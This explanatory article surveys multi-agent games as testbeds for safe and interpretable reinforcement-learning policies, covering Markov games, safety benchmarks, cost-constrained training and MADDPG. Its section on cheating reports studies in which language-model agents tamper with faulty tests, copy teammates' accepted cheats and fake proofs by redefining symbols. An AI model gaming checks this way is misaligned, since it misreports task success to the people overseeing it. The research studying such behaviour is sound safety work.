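# Cooperative-competitive multi-agent games as testbeds for safe and interpretable learned policies

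## What cooperative-competitive games are and why researchers use them

In a cooperative-competitive game, the players' interests are partly shared and partly opposed. In football, for example, teammates want the same result and the other side wants the opposite. When people haggle over a used car, the buyer and seller both gain if they strike a deal, but they disagree about the price. Machine-learning researchers simulate these games, let programs learn to play them by trial and error, and then examine what the programs have learned. They want to know whether the learned behaviour harms other players, whether it still works when the other players change, and whether a person can work out why a program acts as it does.

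### Agents, rewards and policies

Researchers call the learning programs agents. At each step of a game, an agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number the designer has assigned to certain events.

In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) trained agents in a two-dimensional predator-prey game that other groups have since reused. Agents Lab's overview, *Multi-Agent Learning Environments*, gives the rules. Three predators hunt one faster prey around two obstacles. Each agent observes its own position and velocity and the relative positions of everything else, then picks one of five movement actions. When a predator touches the prey, all three predators gain reward and the prey loses some. The prey also loses reward for leaving the field, because otherwise it could simply run away.

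An agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn what it observes into an action. In most of this work the policy is a neural network, a large formula with adjustable numbers. Reinforcement learning adjusts those numbers. The agent starts with more or less random moves and plays many rounds, and the training algorithm changes the network so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. If the predators learn to surround the prey, it is because doing so led to high reward, not because anyone told them to. Since the designer specifies the reward and training produces whatever behaviour achieves it, researchers need to check that behaviour afterwards.

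### The Markov game

The standard mathematical model for a single learner is the Markov decision process. It has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, pointed out that this model cannot represent a second learner, because other agents can appear in it only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. Littman instead adopted the Markov game, a model of several agents acting in a shared changing world.

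The mathematician Lloyd Shapley had already defined the model in 1953 under the name "stochastic game", and Solan and Vieille (2015) credit it in *Stochastic games* as the first general dynamic model of a game. Littman learned of Shapley's work only after publishing his own paper. Littman's later *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* notes that the single-agent model dates from 1957, so the one-player case is a restriction of the many-player one.

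A Markov game for $N$ agents has these parts, here in the version that Lowe and colleagues use, with the predator-prey game as illustration:

- A set of states $S$. One state is a full description of the world at one moment: where all four agents are and how fast they move.
- A set of actions $A_i$ for each agent $i$, such as the five moves.
- A set of observations $O_i$ for each agent. An observation may leave out part of the state, and different agents may see different parts.
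- A transition rule $T$, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the actions of all the agents together.
- A reward function $r_i$ for each agent. The prey's differs from the predators'.

Each agent's policy $\pi_i$ gives the probability of every action it could take, given its observation. Training tries to raise the agent's expected return, the discounted sum of its rewards over a game of $T$ steps (the letter does double duty in this literature):

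$$R_i = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_i^t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 received three steps later is worth $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$ now.

Because $T$ and every $r_i$ depend on all agents' actions, an agent's return depends on policies it does not control. A Markov decision process always has a best policy, but a Markov game may have no policy that is best for every set of co-players (the other agents in the game, whether partners, opponents or bystanders). A policy can therefore be evaluated only with respect to a specified set of co-players.

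### Three kinds of incentive

The reward functions determine the type of game. In the simplest games, two players each move once, and a small table describes the whole game. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the reward of the player who chooses the row, and the second is the reward of the player who chooses the column.

With **shared reward**, all agents receive the same number. Suppose two delivery robots meet in a corridor and each must keep to one side:

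| | Keep left | Keep right |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Keep right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither robot has any reason to mislead the other, but the game is still not trivial because it has two equally good solutions. Both robots can keep left, or both can keep right. A robot that has always trained with partners that keep left will block the corridor when it meets one that keeps right.

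In a **zero-sum** game the rewards in every cell add up to zero, so whatever one player wins the other loses. Rock, paper, scissors is the usual example:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Paper** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Scissors** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, any predictable choice loses to an opponent who has noticed it. Littman therefore uses the minimax rule from game theory, which selects the policy with the best average score against its toughest opponent. Here that means playing each move a third of the time, which guarantees an average score of 0 against any opponent.

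**Mixed incentives** cover everything in between, and the prisoner's dilemma is the most studied case. Two suspects sit in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers each of them freedom for testifying against the other. To cooperate is to stay silent, and to defect is to confess:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting is better either way, and the same reasoning holds for the column player, so two self-interested players end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) defines the game by the order of its payoffs rather than their exact values, $T > R > P > S$.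 Here $T$ is the temptation to defect alone (5), $R$ is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), $P$ is the punishment for mutual defection (1), and $S$ is the payoff of the "sucker" who cooperates alone (0).

In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play a game with this structure a hundred times in a row. Repetition lets each player reward or punish what the other did earlier. Agents in a Markov game can do the same if they can observe or remember one another's past behaviour.

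Games with mixed incentives are by far the most common kind. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) place games on a spectrum from pure common interest to pure conflict. Of the 144 distinct games in which two players have two moves each and only the ranking of outcomes matters, the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Pure conflict is even rarer with three players, since two of them can usually gain by joining forces against the third. Research attention has not followed these proportions. In a rough keyword analysis, Dafoe and colleagues found that around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics. One reason they give is that two-player zero-sum games are convenient to study, because they have efficient exact solutions with worst-case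 guarantees. Games outside that class are much harder, and Littman, in a retrospective, doubts whether the general case "can be meaningfully solved" at all.

### Two things called "cooperative-competitive"

The phrase covers two situations that pose different problems for safety.

In a team game, teammates have identical interests and oppose another team. In predator-prey, for example, a team of three plays against a team of one. The difficulty within a team is skill, because agents must learn where each of them should go and whether their own action or a teammate's earned the reward. A shared reward does not produce teamwork by itself. Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021), in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, trained predators and prey that each treated the others as part of the environment, and report that the agents did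 well individually but failed to learn to cooperate with allies.

In a mixed-motive game, the same two players have both shared and conflicting interests. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning*, illustrate this with football. In ordinary football, every player wants the team to win, so a player can trust a teammate to pass when passing gives the better chance of a goal. If each player earns a bonus for every goal they score, the teammate may prefer to shoot, so the player can no longer rely on the pass, although personal and team interests still mostly agree. If the opposing manager then offers a far larger sum to the first player to score an own goal, each player does best by scoring one before anyone else does. This is a social dilemma, a mixed-motive game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. The prisoner's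 dilemma is the two-player version, and overfishing is an example with many players.

Researchers label these games inconsistently. Lee and colleagues classify predator-prey as "mixed", while Agents Lab calls the same game "competitive". It is not strictly zero-sum, because the prey's loss cancels only one predator's gain and three predators each receive that gain. The distinction that matters for safety is whether an agent can have reason to betray its own partner. In a pure team game it cannot, so we can learn little about trust, deception or broken promises from how agents cooperate there.

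### Why train agents in such games

One reason researchers use these games is that competition makes the task harder as the opponents improve, at roughly the pace the agent can manage. Lowe and colleagues call this a natural curriculum. Researchers usually arrange it through self-play, which means training an agent against or alongside copies of itself, current or past. A copy is about as strong as the agent, so the games stay close, and nobody has to program a good opponent by hand. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo trained this way, as did later agents for capture the flag and hide-and-seek. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that competitive games are easy to score by whether the AI won.

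A high win rate can be misleading, however, as Littman's 1994 experiments showed. The game was a tiny version of football for two players on a four-by-five grid. Littman trained one policy against an identical learner using ordinary Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. The policy won 99.5% of its games against a random player and 76.3% against a hand-written one. But when Littman froze the policy and trained a new challenger to beat it, the policy won no games. Q-learning produces predictable policies, and in this game every predictable attack has a perfect defence. A policy trained with a minimax version of the algorithm, which can randomise its moves, still won 37.5% of its games against its own challenger.

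A second reason is that agents in use will meet people and other agents, mostly in situations that mix common and conflicting interests. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a car that needs to cross several lanes of heavy traffic. Another car may be willing to make space, but only if the first one commits to moving along and not staying in its lane. An agent trained only on two-player zero-sum games has had no chance to learn how such an arrangement works. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* also criticizes shared-reward games, which avoid the harder problems of cooperation because everyone already agrees on the goal.

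Researchers also use these games because tests of a single agent leave out interaction. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), which describes a suite of multi-agent test worlds, calls research that ignores interaction "solipsistic", the word Littman used for the single-agent model in 1994. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) sorts the failures that interaction can cause into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), single-agent safety evaluations cannot predict such dynamics. This is true almost by definition for collusion, which requires at least two agents. The claim is less obvious for an agent that passes its mistakes on to others, because a single-agent test might well catch the original mistake, though not how far it spreads.

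*GT-HarmBench* (2026) argues that earlier multi-agent benchmarks each covered a single game or a narrow class of games, and that they focused on conflict and neglected miscoordination. It instead starts from the full set of two-player, two-move games and matches AI risks to each game's structure.

### What "safe" and "interpretable" mean here

In this setting, a safe policy does little harm to others, keeps working when others behave in unfamiliar ways, and does not exploit its partners. A policy can meet one of these requirements while failing another.

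How to measure harm depends on the game. In a zero-sum game, players are meant to make their opponents lose, and the total reward is always zero, so neither the opponent's loss nor the total reward is a useful measure of harm. Losses to teammates and bystanders are more informative, which is why TanksWorld, a simulated tank battle built for safety research, is about more than winning. For mixed-motive games, Agapiou and colleagues suggest placing the trained agents among unfamiliar ones and checking whether the unfamiliar agents' average reward falls. They regard such a fall as a possible sign of how the trained agents would affect people. Because an average can hide harm to a single agent, Du and colleagues list other measures, such as the reward of the worst-off agent and the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality.

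Agents that train together can overfit to one another, which makes their policies less robust. Lowe and colleagues warn that a policy may become strong against its competitors this way but fail when they change their behavior.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how robustness can conflict with fair dealing. A policy that always defects is as robust as possible because it never gets less than 1, but it gets 5 against every cooperative partner and leaves that partner with 0. A policy that always cooperates exploits nobody but is helpless against a defector. Du and colleagues describe the aim as a policy between these two, which cooperates with partners who reciprocate and stays robust to those who try to take advantage. Such a policy has to distinguish the two kinds of partner, often from a few moves by a stranger.

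A policy can be interpretable in two senses. In the first, its designers build it so that a person can follow each decision. For example, they can include a concept bottleneck, a layer of the network that must predict features with human names, such as "the prey is cornered", and have the policy choose its action from those predictions. Researchers have built policies like this for robots that play tag. In the second, researchers train an ordinary network and explain it afterwards. They can use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a named fact from the network's internal activity. They can also intervene by overwriting a value inside the policy to see whether the behaviour changes.

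Simulated games suit both approaches because the simulator records the true state of the world. If a signal in a predator's network is thought to mean "the prey is cornered", a researcher can check it against the prey's actual position. Explanations of a player's behavior must also account for the other players. A predator that swings left may be chasing the prey or covering a gap that its teammates usually leave, and an observer can't tell which from its behavior alone until the teammates change.

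## How safety testing differs from single-agent benchmarks

Most safety benchmarks for reinforcement learning contain one learning agent. The environment may be dangerous, but nothing else in it learns or has its own reward. Two suites, one from 2017 and one from 2019, set the pattern that later ones follow.

### Tests with one agent

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small puzzles on grids of at most 10 × 10 cells. They cover eight safety problems, such as whether an agent interferes with its own off switch and whether it behaves differently when no supervisor is present. Each puzzle has two scores. The agent learns from the reward $R$ but never sees the performance score $R^*$, which measures what the designers wanted.

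In the boat race, for example, the designers want the agent to sail clockwise around a track, and it earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. It can earn just as much by stepping back and forth on a single arrow, which keeps $R$ high while $R^*$, which counts net clockwise progress, stays near zero. Leike and colleagues call this a specification problem because $R$ leaves out part of what the designers want. In their robustness problems, $R$ and $R^*$ are the same, and the difficulty comes from changed or hostile conditions. Two standard learning algorithms of the time became quite good at earning the visible reward $R$ but did badly on the hidden score $R^*$ in the specification problems.

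*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, which has 18 environments with safety requirements. In each, a simulated robot moves through clutter to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box. It receives a reward for the task and a separate cost, normally 1 for every time step in which it does something unsafe. Ray, Achiam and Amodei measured the average reward and cost per episode. They also measured the average cost over the whole of training, because a robot that learns in the real world can do damage while it learns. They scaled the results so that an algorithm that ignored costs scored 1.0 on each measure. Adding a cost limit to the same algorithm reduced the excess cost to 0.026 and the reward to 0.24.

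Some Safety Gym environments contain "gremlins", moving objects that the robot must not touch. They are the suite's closest equivalent to other players, but they have no rewards and don't learn.

Safety Gym's maintained successor, Safety-Gymnasium, is now a standard test. *SB-TRPO* (2025) and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) both use it, and *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it along with a similar robot suite and a driving simulator. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer suite that runs on graphics processors, which makes training up to 200 times faster. The paper compares seven safe-learning methods on eight robot tasks, counting a policy as safe if its safety cost per episode stays below 25, and finds that no method does best on every task.

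Researchers have also turned the gridworlds into text puzzles for language models. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four models a text picture of the grid and a list of possible moves, without explaining the goal. In the off-switch puzzle, the hidden score measures whether a model lets itself be interrupted. One model scored high only because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked onto it. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) pairs five gridworlds with realistic tasks, such as migrating a database, that pose the same dangers.

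### What freezing the other players does

A single-agent test can include other players, provided their policies never change. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states as a formal result that a Markov game becomes a single-agent problem for the remaining agent when every other player's policy is fixed.

Suppose that every player sees the full state $s$. Agent $i$ chooses an action $a_i$, and the others together choose $a_{-i}$, where $-i$ means "everyone except $i$". Their frozen policies give each combination a probability $\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)$. The transition rule and reward that agent $i$ faces are then

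$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

$$\bar r_i(s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, r_i(s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

Both lines are weighted averages over what the other agents might do. Suppose a cornered prey breaks left 70% of the time and right 30% of the time, and a predator can block only one side. Blocking the left catches the prey with probability 0.7, just as it would catch a ball that rolled left 70% of the time. For the predator, the prey's policy is therefore part of the transition rule, like the layout of the obstacles.

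Fixing the co-players' policies is useful because it reduces a game to a single-agent problem, and single-agent problems are much better understood. *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (2024) notes that an agent always has a best response to fixed co-players, meaning a policy that does at least as well against them as any other. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) also fixes the opponent's policy to define best responses in zero-sum games.

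But $\pi_{-i}$ appears in both formulas, so the agent's score holds only for one fixed set of co-players.

Leike and colleagues left multi-agent problems out of their 2017 suite of safety gridworlds because they found them harder to express in that form, but the suite's "friend or foe" puzzle is close to a multi-agent problem. The agent chooses between two boxes, one of which contains a reward. In one room, a friendly program predicts the agent's choice from its past choices and puts the reward in that box. In another, a hostile program puts the reward in the box the agent is least likely to open.

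Compare a policy that always opens the left box with one that picks a box at random. Once the friend and foe have had time to learn the agent's habits, its chance of finding the reward is:

| | With the friend | With the foe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Random** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The predictable policy does better than the other policy with the friend and worse with the foe. A benchmark that tested each policy with the friend and the foe equally often would give both an average score of 0.5, so this difference wouldn't show. With more policies, there may be no overall ranking, as in rock, paper, scissors.

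The friend and foe also remember what the agent did, which complicates the reduction. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* handles this by adding the co-players' memory to the state. If the agent cannot see that memory, its single-agent problem is only partly observable, as Leike and colleagues note of friend or foe. If the co-players keep learning between episodes, $T_i$ and $\bar r_i$ keep changing too, and Q-learning is no longer guaranteed to find the best policy.

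### Counting different kinds of harm

A safety test for a game also has to record who was harmed, most simply by counting each kind of damage separately. *TanksWorld* (Rivera, Lyons and colleagues, 2020) is a simulated tank battle designed to do this. Rivera and colleagues objected that each of the 2017 gridworlds has only one AI-controlled entity, so it cannot test how agents work with teammates or people.

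In the main example, two teams of five tanks fight in an arena with trees, buildings and two neutral tanks that move at random. Each tank sees only nearby enemies, plus any that teammates within communication range report. Researchers can change that range, change the number of neutral tanks, or replace some teammates with policies trained to imitate human players.

The simulator returns separate counts of the enemies, allies and neutral tanks that each tank destroys. Rivera and colleagues let researchers choose how to combine these counts, but give an example in which a tank gains 1 point for each enemy it destroys, loses 1 for each ally or neutral tank it destroys, and loses 1 if it dies. Scores range from 5, for destroying the whole enemy team, to −7, for destroying all four teammates and both neutral tanks and then dying.

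A single score can hide a lot. Here are two tanks that both survive:

| | Enemies destroyed | Allies destroyed | Neutral tanks destroyed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tank A** | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Tank B** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Tank A wins the battle but destroys three tanks that it should have left alone, two of them neutral. Tank B harms only enemies, and both score 2. If a designer raises the penalty for destroying a neutral tank from 1 to 3, A's score falls to −2 while B's stays at 2. Reporting how many tanks of each type were destroyed lets other researchers see what happened and apply their own weights.

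The 2020 paper offers a way to measure harm but reports no trained policies, so it does not show how much harm trained agents do. It leaves baseline results and a planned competition to later work.

### Setting a limit on cost

Penalties like those in TanksWorld are hard to choose. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, the car may do best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. The alternative is to choose an acceptable collision rate and let the training algorithm raise the fine until the car's collision rate falls to that level.

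In mathematical terms, the designer wants the policy with the highest expected reward $J_r$ among those whose expected cost $J_c$ stays within a limit $d$:

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

Researchers usually solve this in its Lagrangian form, which turns the limit into an adjustable fine $\lambda$:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda \left( J_c(\pi) - d \right)$$

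Training alternates between improving the policy under the current collision penalty and adjusting that penalty. Suppose the limit is 20 collisions per episode, the policy averages 30, and the step size is 0.05. The penalty goes up by $0.05 \times (30 - 20) = 0.5$. If the average later drops to 16, the penalty goes down by 0.2. The penalty can never fall below zero, so the agent gets no bonus for being safer than the limit requires.

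With several agents, the designer must also decide whether to limit unsafe events for each agent or for the whole team. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches. Suppose three agents have a team limit of 30 collisions. If one agent causes 28 and the others cause 1 each, the team meets its limit, but the first agent would far exceed an individual limit of 10. Aydeniz and colleagues still argue for team limits in cooperative tasks, because a collision between two agents can make the whole team fail. However, training must then estimate how many unsafe events to expect from every agent's observations and actions, which gets harder as the team grows.

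One study found that cost limits can make agents too cautious to learn the task. An agent that never moves rarely collides with anything, but it also never learns to work with its teammates. The study's remedy was to give agents a bonus for observations unlike those they had already made in the same episode.

The tests used three particle worlds, simple two-dimensional games from the same family as the predator-prey game. In each, three cooperating agents faced one adversary, which was also learning and had no cost limit. The cooperating agents incurred a cost for collisions. In predator-prey, and in a game where the adversary tries to push the team away from a landmark, teams with a cost limit but no bonus stood still early in training to avoid collisions and eventually failed the task. Teams with the bonus earned high rewards at low collision cost. Whether the limit applied to each agent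 or to the team made no significant difference.

In the third game, both sides try to reach the same landmark. All the methods earned similar rewards, but the team with the bonus and a shared limit reached its best performance in about half as many training steps as the teams without the bonus, and met the cost limit sooner. Aydeniz and colleagues' headline figure, a reduction in unsafe behaviour of up to 50%, comes from another test in which rovers explore together without an opponent.

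Evaluations need to report cost together with task reward, because the motionless teams would look like the safest agents in the experiment if judged on collisions alone. In a game, $J_c$ also depends on the co-players, just as $J_r$ does, so a team that stays within its cost limit against one adversary might exceed it against another that deliberately drives into it. Single-agent suites mostly avoid this problem.

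### Measuring what happens to bystanders

Counts and cost limits cover only harms that the designer anticipated. Agapiou and colleagues suggest tracking bystanders' returns, which doesn't require listing harms in advance. In Melting Pot, the main score is the average return of the focal population, the agents under test. The average and inequality of returns in the background population, the unfamiliar agents around them, are secondary measures for judging whether the tested agents are fit for practical use.

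For a background population $B$, the average is

$$\bar R_B = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{j \in B} R_j$$

A fall in this average can reveal a side effect that does not harm the focal agents, such as pollution that drifts onto someone else's land.

Four fishing boats might each catch 10 tonnes before a fleet of trained agents joins them. Afterwards, two might catch 14 tonnes each and the other two 6 tonnes each. Their average catch would still be 10 tonnes, but their Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, would rise from 0 to 0.2.

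Both measures need a baseline. A crowded fishery yields less per boat no matter who joins it, so a fair comparison would replace the trained agents with the same number of other agents, perhaps more background agents.

A fall in a bystander's return isn't always a harm worth preventing. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the trained agents stop cooperating with a partner that always defects, that partner's return falls from 5 to 1, and the drop is recorded as damage. Researchers have to look at how the background agents were behaving beforehand to tell self-defence from aggression.

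### Cheating alone and in a group

These measures matter partly because how an agent behaves alone is not a good guide to how it behaves in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with language models that write code. Reward hacking here means cheating on a task to pass an automatic check.

Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and fixed the designs and predictions in advance. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass by breaking these rules. Some agents worked alone, while others could open a record of their teammates' code,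 usually with each submission labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Among those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Most experiments used a single OpenAI model, but other OpenAI models showed the same pattern. With GPT-4.1, one accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86%.

The presence of teammates only partly explains the cheating. The team instructions also included a sentence stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. But the sentence is not the main cause, because 68 of 84 agents still cheated when Vaid removed it and left an accepted cheat in the record.

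Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, or the record may simply show them a method that works. Evidence supports both. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so the label matters. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated.

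Cheating also spread without any labels. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Claude Opus 5.5, however, never copied the accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid warns that differences between models may depend on the setting, since Hu and colleagues, in another 2026 study, found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The effect also faded in some conditions, such as when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In that condition, 39% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% where the first agent had seen no cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often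 such cheating starts or spreads in ordinary use.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents trying to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent discovered that it could make a conjecture trivially true by redefining its symbols. The platform automatically saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones while looking for good techniques.

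Cases like this cannot show by themselves that exposure causes cheating. In a different incident, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agents probably would not have found the message board carrying the exploits unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because Vaid decided which agents saw a cheat.

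### The case for testing one agent

Single-agent tests take less compute, and their defenders can also argue that they are easier to reproduce and better at isolating a cause. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method ten times on each task, and found that their confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five runs and only slowly after that, whereas Agapiou and colleagues made three runs per world for each method, with a billion steps for each agent. Part of this gap is due to engineering, since fast multi-agent simulators such as JaxMARL now exist. But none of the fast multi-agent benchmarks in Tomilin and colleagues' list of popular benchmarks is designed for safety.

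Multi-agent results are also harder to reproduce because the co-players are part of the test. Another laboratory needs the same co-player policies as well as the same simulator. If it trains new co-players, $T_i$ changes and the scores are no longer comparable.

As for isolating causes, Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, shows how much a researcher gains by scripting the partners. In Malenfant's game, an agent can do a small task for a reward of 0.35, or give that up and pay a price $k$ to discover a danger that threatens its partner. The scripted partner always makes correct use of the warning, so the team succeeds if the agent pays and fails if it does not. If $\alpha$ is the agent's share of a team reward worth 1 in total, paying is in its own interest when

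$$\alpha > 0.35 + k$$

Malenfant varied $\alpha$ and $k$ separately. GPT-5.6 Sol never paid when $\alpha$ was just below this boundary and always paid when $\alpha$ was just above it. If its partners had been free to vary, attributing the change to this one incentive would have been much harder.

With live partners, a team's success can be misleading. When Malenfant used an automatic method to improve the prompts of a team of Muse Spark 1.1 agents, its success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the rate at which the agents paid to check for danger fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The agents were relying on the most attractive option in the game always being the dangerous one. When Malenfant broke that link, success fell to 12.5%, and when the least attractive option became the dangerous one, it fell to zero.

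Many of Vaid's experiments have the same structure as Malenfant's scripted game. One live agent reads a record that Vaid prepared in advance, so its teammates' behavior is fixed and it faces a single-agent problem. A single-agent test can therefore detect a group effect if it includes the right material from other agents. Vaid recommends that developers let models see other agents' graded work during testing, which could mean adding one file to an existing test.

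Finding the right cheats to plant may still require running a real group of agents first. Vaid planted some cheats taken from agents in an earlier team experiment and others written by the experimenters. Agents copied the real cheats in 48 of 84 cases and the experimenters' cheats in 11 of 84.

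## How policies are trained alongside other learners

Freezing the other players turns a game into a single-agent problem, but in most training runs the other players are learning too.

### Why ordinary reinforcement learning struggles

When agents learn alongside each other, the environment changes from each agent's point of view as the others learn. Researchers call this non-stationarity. For example, if a cornered prey breaks left 70% of the time, a predator that learns to block the left will do well until the prey learns to break right. The predator then catches the prey much less often, even though neither its policy nor the playing field has changed.

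Stored experience also becomes outdated. Deep Q-learning and similar methods keep past steps in a replay buffer and learn from random samples of it, which reduces the new data they need and makes training more stable. In a game, the buffer fills with records of how the other players used to behave. In a predator-prey game, for example, long after the prey has switched to breaking right, the predator is still learning from steps in which blocking the left worked.

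The third difficulty is that each agent's reward depends on all the agents' actions. A predator can make the right move and earn nothing because a teammate left a gap. Lowe and colleagues use a small game to show how quickly this problem gets worse as the number of agents grows.

In the game, $N$ agents each choose 0 or 1, once and at the same time. Agent $i$ chooses 1 with probability $\theta_i$, and every $\theta_i$ starts at 0.5. All the agents get a reward of 1 if every one of them chooses 1, and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is $J = \theta_1 \theta_2 \cdots \theta_N$, so each agent should raise its own probability:

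$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} = \prod_{j \neq i} \theta_j = 0.5^{N-1} \text{ at the start}$$

The agents don't have access to this formula. Instead, they play a round, and a policy-gradient method estimates the slope for each agent as the reward times $\partial \log P(a_i) / \partial \theta_i$. If all the agents chose 1, each agent's estimate is $1 \times 1/0.5 = 2$, which points in the right direction. In every other round the reward is 0, so the estimates are 0 and the policies don't change. A single sample therefore points in the right direction with probability $0.5^N$, which is one round in 4 with two agents and one in 1,024 with ten.

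Lowe and colleagues state this result for a game that rewards the agents when they all choose 1 or all choose 0, but their proof uses a game that rewards them only when they all choose 1. In the first game, the pull towards 1 and the pull towards 0 cancel out when every agent starts at 0.5, so the true slope is zero and has no direction for the agents to follow.

### MADDPG step by step

Lowe and colleagues' solution was MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), which extends the single-agent method DDPG. DDPG trains an actor network, which is the policy, and a critic network, which estimates the return that will follow an action. The algorithm uses the critic's estimate to improve the actor.

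In MADDPG, each agent's actor takes only that agent's observation as input, while its critic takes the observations and actions of all the agents. This centralised critic is practical because training happens in a simulator, where all this information is available. Each agent has a separate critic, so opponents can have conflicting rewards. After training, researchers discard the critics and the agents act on their own observations.

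Training repeats these steps:

1. Each agent $i$ takes the action $\mu_i(o_i)$ that its actor proposes, plus some random noise so that it tries new things.
2. The algorithm stores all the observations $\mathbf{x}$, the actions, the rewards and the next observations $\mathbf{x}'$ in the replay buffer.
3. It draws a random batch of stored steps and computes a target for each critic. Here $Q'_i$ and $\mu'_j$ are slowly updated copies of the networks, which keep the target steady:

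$$y = r_i + \gamma\, Q'_i(\mathbf{x}', a'_1, \ldots, a'_N), \quad a'_j = \mu'_j(o'_j)$$

4. It adjusts the critic to reduce its average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \ldots, a_N) - y\right)^2\right]$$

5. It adjusts the actor's parameters $\theta_i$ in the direction that raises the critic's estimate:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\theta_i} \mu_i(o_i)\, \nabla_{a_i} Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \ldots, a_N)\big|_{a_i = \mu_i(o_i)}\right]$$

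6. It moves the slow copies 1% of the way towards the current networks.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1, the slow critic values the next situation at 4, and $\gamma$ is 0.95. The target is $1 + 0.95 \times 4 = 4.8$. If the critic estimated 4, its squared error is $(4.8 - 4)^2 = 0.64$. In step 5, the term $\nabla_{a_i} Q_i$ measures how the estimate would change if agent $i$ acted slightly differently while the other agents' actions stayed the same. The other term converts that into a change to the network.

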